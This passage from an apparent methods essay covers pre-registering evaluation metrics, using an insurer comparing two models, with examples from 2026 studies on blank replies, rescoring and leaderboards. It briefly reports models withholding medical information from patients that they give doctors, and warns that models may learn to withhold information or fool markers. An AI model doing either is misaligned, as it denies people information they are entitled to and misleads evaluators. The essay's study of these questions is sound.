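| Verdict | A model wins if the whole interval for its lead is above 0.10. Otherwise, buy the cheaper one |
| Secondary metrics | Accuracy, share of wrong answers, and the score with penalties of 2 and 8. None of these can change the verdict |
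| Changes | Record the date and reason, and whether anyone had seen scores. Keep the original plan |

The prompt should also tell both models about the penalty, although many models barely respond to one.

Smaller scoring choices, such as how to treat blank replies, should also be fixed in advance because they can reverse a result. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. It presented the same cases as questions from patients and from doctors, and scored the harm from missing information from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had reached the length limit, but it always answered the patients. If a blank reply counts as the worst possible harm, GPT-5.2 seems to withhold more from doctors. The study's registration said to exclude blank replies, and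 the remaining cases show more withholding from patients, by 0.41 points.

Excluding blank replies makes sense in a study of deliberate withholding, but a hospital choosing a model would probably want to count them, since a doctor who gets one has no answer.

A study can choose one rule for extracting answers as primary and also report results under a second. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered a more flexible reading of the models' answers as primary and reported the results of a strict reading beside it. Readers can then see whether the result depends on formatting, but the strict reading can't replace the primary one once the results are known.

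The smallest difference that counts should depend on its value to the user, and the test has to be large enough to detect it. If the standard deviation of the difference between A's and B's scores on a question is about 1.3, 2,000 questions give a margin of error of about 0.06. B's lead of 0.17 would then have an interval from 0.11 to 0.23, so B would win. But if B's true lead is 0.17, B would win a test of this size only about two times in three, so the insurer might prefer to use more questions.

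Šuppa and Kopčan registered the hypothesis that fine-tuning removes the same share of errors in languages with a lot of web text as in those with little. They decided in advance to count a difference of up to 8 percentage points as equivalent. The observed difference was 3.4 points, and its interval, from −0.6 to 7.3, was within that limit, so the hypothesis passed. With a stricter limit of 5 points, the test would have had almost no chance of passing even if the true difference were zero.

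It also helps to decide in advance how to describe a failure. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, reports "no difference was detected" whenever an interval includes zero. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models can say about their own behaviour, prepared replacement text for each claim in case it failed, then scored the test questions once and reported three claims as failures.

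### Recording changes and releasing the outputs

Plans change for good reasons, and a dated record lets readers judge the changes. Li registered the evaluation of one model and later the same day added rules for a second, before that model had made any test predictions. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) kept its criteria in a version-control system, which records every edit, and ruled out changing the original file even to fix a genuine flaw. A long record can be hard to use, though. Lu and colleagues logged 147 dated amendments to their audit of ranking reversals, and few readers will check them all.

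The insurer should also keep every raw output, extracted answer and mark, along with the answer key and scoring code. Another company could then rescore both models with a different cut-off or answer key without running them again, which it couldn't do from published averages alone.

One part of the analysis in *IatroBench* uses 785 scored responses, but Gringras no longer has the full records for 245 of them. Others can still check the results on missing information because those scores survive. They can't fully check the results on harmful statements because the scores for those 245 responses are gone.

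Sometimes the outputs can't be public, because customers' questions may contain private details and developers may train on published questions. The insurer could release the marks with anonymous question numbers, which is enough to apply a different penalty, and let an outside auditor see the text. Šuppa and Kopčan plan to release identifiers and code that others can use to rebuild their test from the original datasets, but not the text.

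### What if the fixed metric is wrong?

A metric fixed in advance can still be the wrong one. Suppose the insurer learns after the test that a typical mistake costs $2, not $20. The penalty should then have been 0.4, which makes A the better model. The insurer can buy A, but it should report that B won under the original plan, explain the new estimate and show the new result. Readers can then decide whether the explanation is convincing.

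Scoring bugs are easier to correct if the models' outputs have been kept. The insurer should fix the scoring code and run it on all the stored answers from both models, because fixing only the mistakes that one supplier complains about would favour that supplier. Hugging Face likewise re-evaluated every model on the leaderboard when it replaced its faulty mathematics checker. XDecideBench gives each score a signature that identifies the version of the scoring code, the data and the settings, and it never ranks scores with different signatures together.

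A metric can also stop distinguishing between models as they improve. If both of the insurer's models get 99% of answers right, they are equally good for its purposes and it can buy the cheaper one. A researcher tracking progress needs a harder test or a finer metric for the next round. Neither case justifies changing the metric during a comparison.

A more serious objection is that developers may train their models to do well on a known metric. Gringras argues that if developers penalise harmful statements but not harmful omissions, models may learn to withhold useful information. A registration can stay private until the results are out, but a metric in regular use will become known, and it is only fair to tell suppliers what the buyer wants. New questions in every round make answers harder to memorise. It also helps if the metric closely matches the use, because the insurer wants a model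 that learns to make fewer expensive mistakes, as long as it hasn't just learned to fool the people who mark the answers.

Different users may need different metrics. One insurer could use B to answer customers directly and A to draft replies for employees to check, with a primary metric for each job. The people who run a public leaderboard don't know its users, so they can't choose a primary metric for each user's job. They have two main alternatives to a single metric.

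Reporting every metric on the leaderboard would let some readers find the one they need, but it wouldn't settle which model is better, and every company could advertise the metric on which its model does best. Marking one metric as primary and explaining why would reduce that problem without removing any information.

The leaderboard could also rank one model above another only if every reasonable metric agrees. Such a ranking is more reliable for someone whose needs are unknown, but it may leave many pairs tied, as Lu and colleagues found with translation systems. The result also depends on which metrics count as reasonable. B beats A at every penalty from 2 to 8, but adding plain accuracy to the list would leave the two models unranked. So the leaderboard would have to fix its list of metrics in advance, just as the insurer has to fix its penalty.

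With either approach, the leaderboard's organisers can publish corrected versions of the metric and rescore old outputs. Rescoring is enough only when the change is to the scoring. If the organisers rewrite the prompt or allow longer answers, they have to run every model again, and by then some companies may have withdrawn the models that were originally tested.
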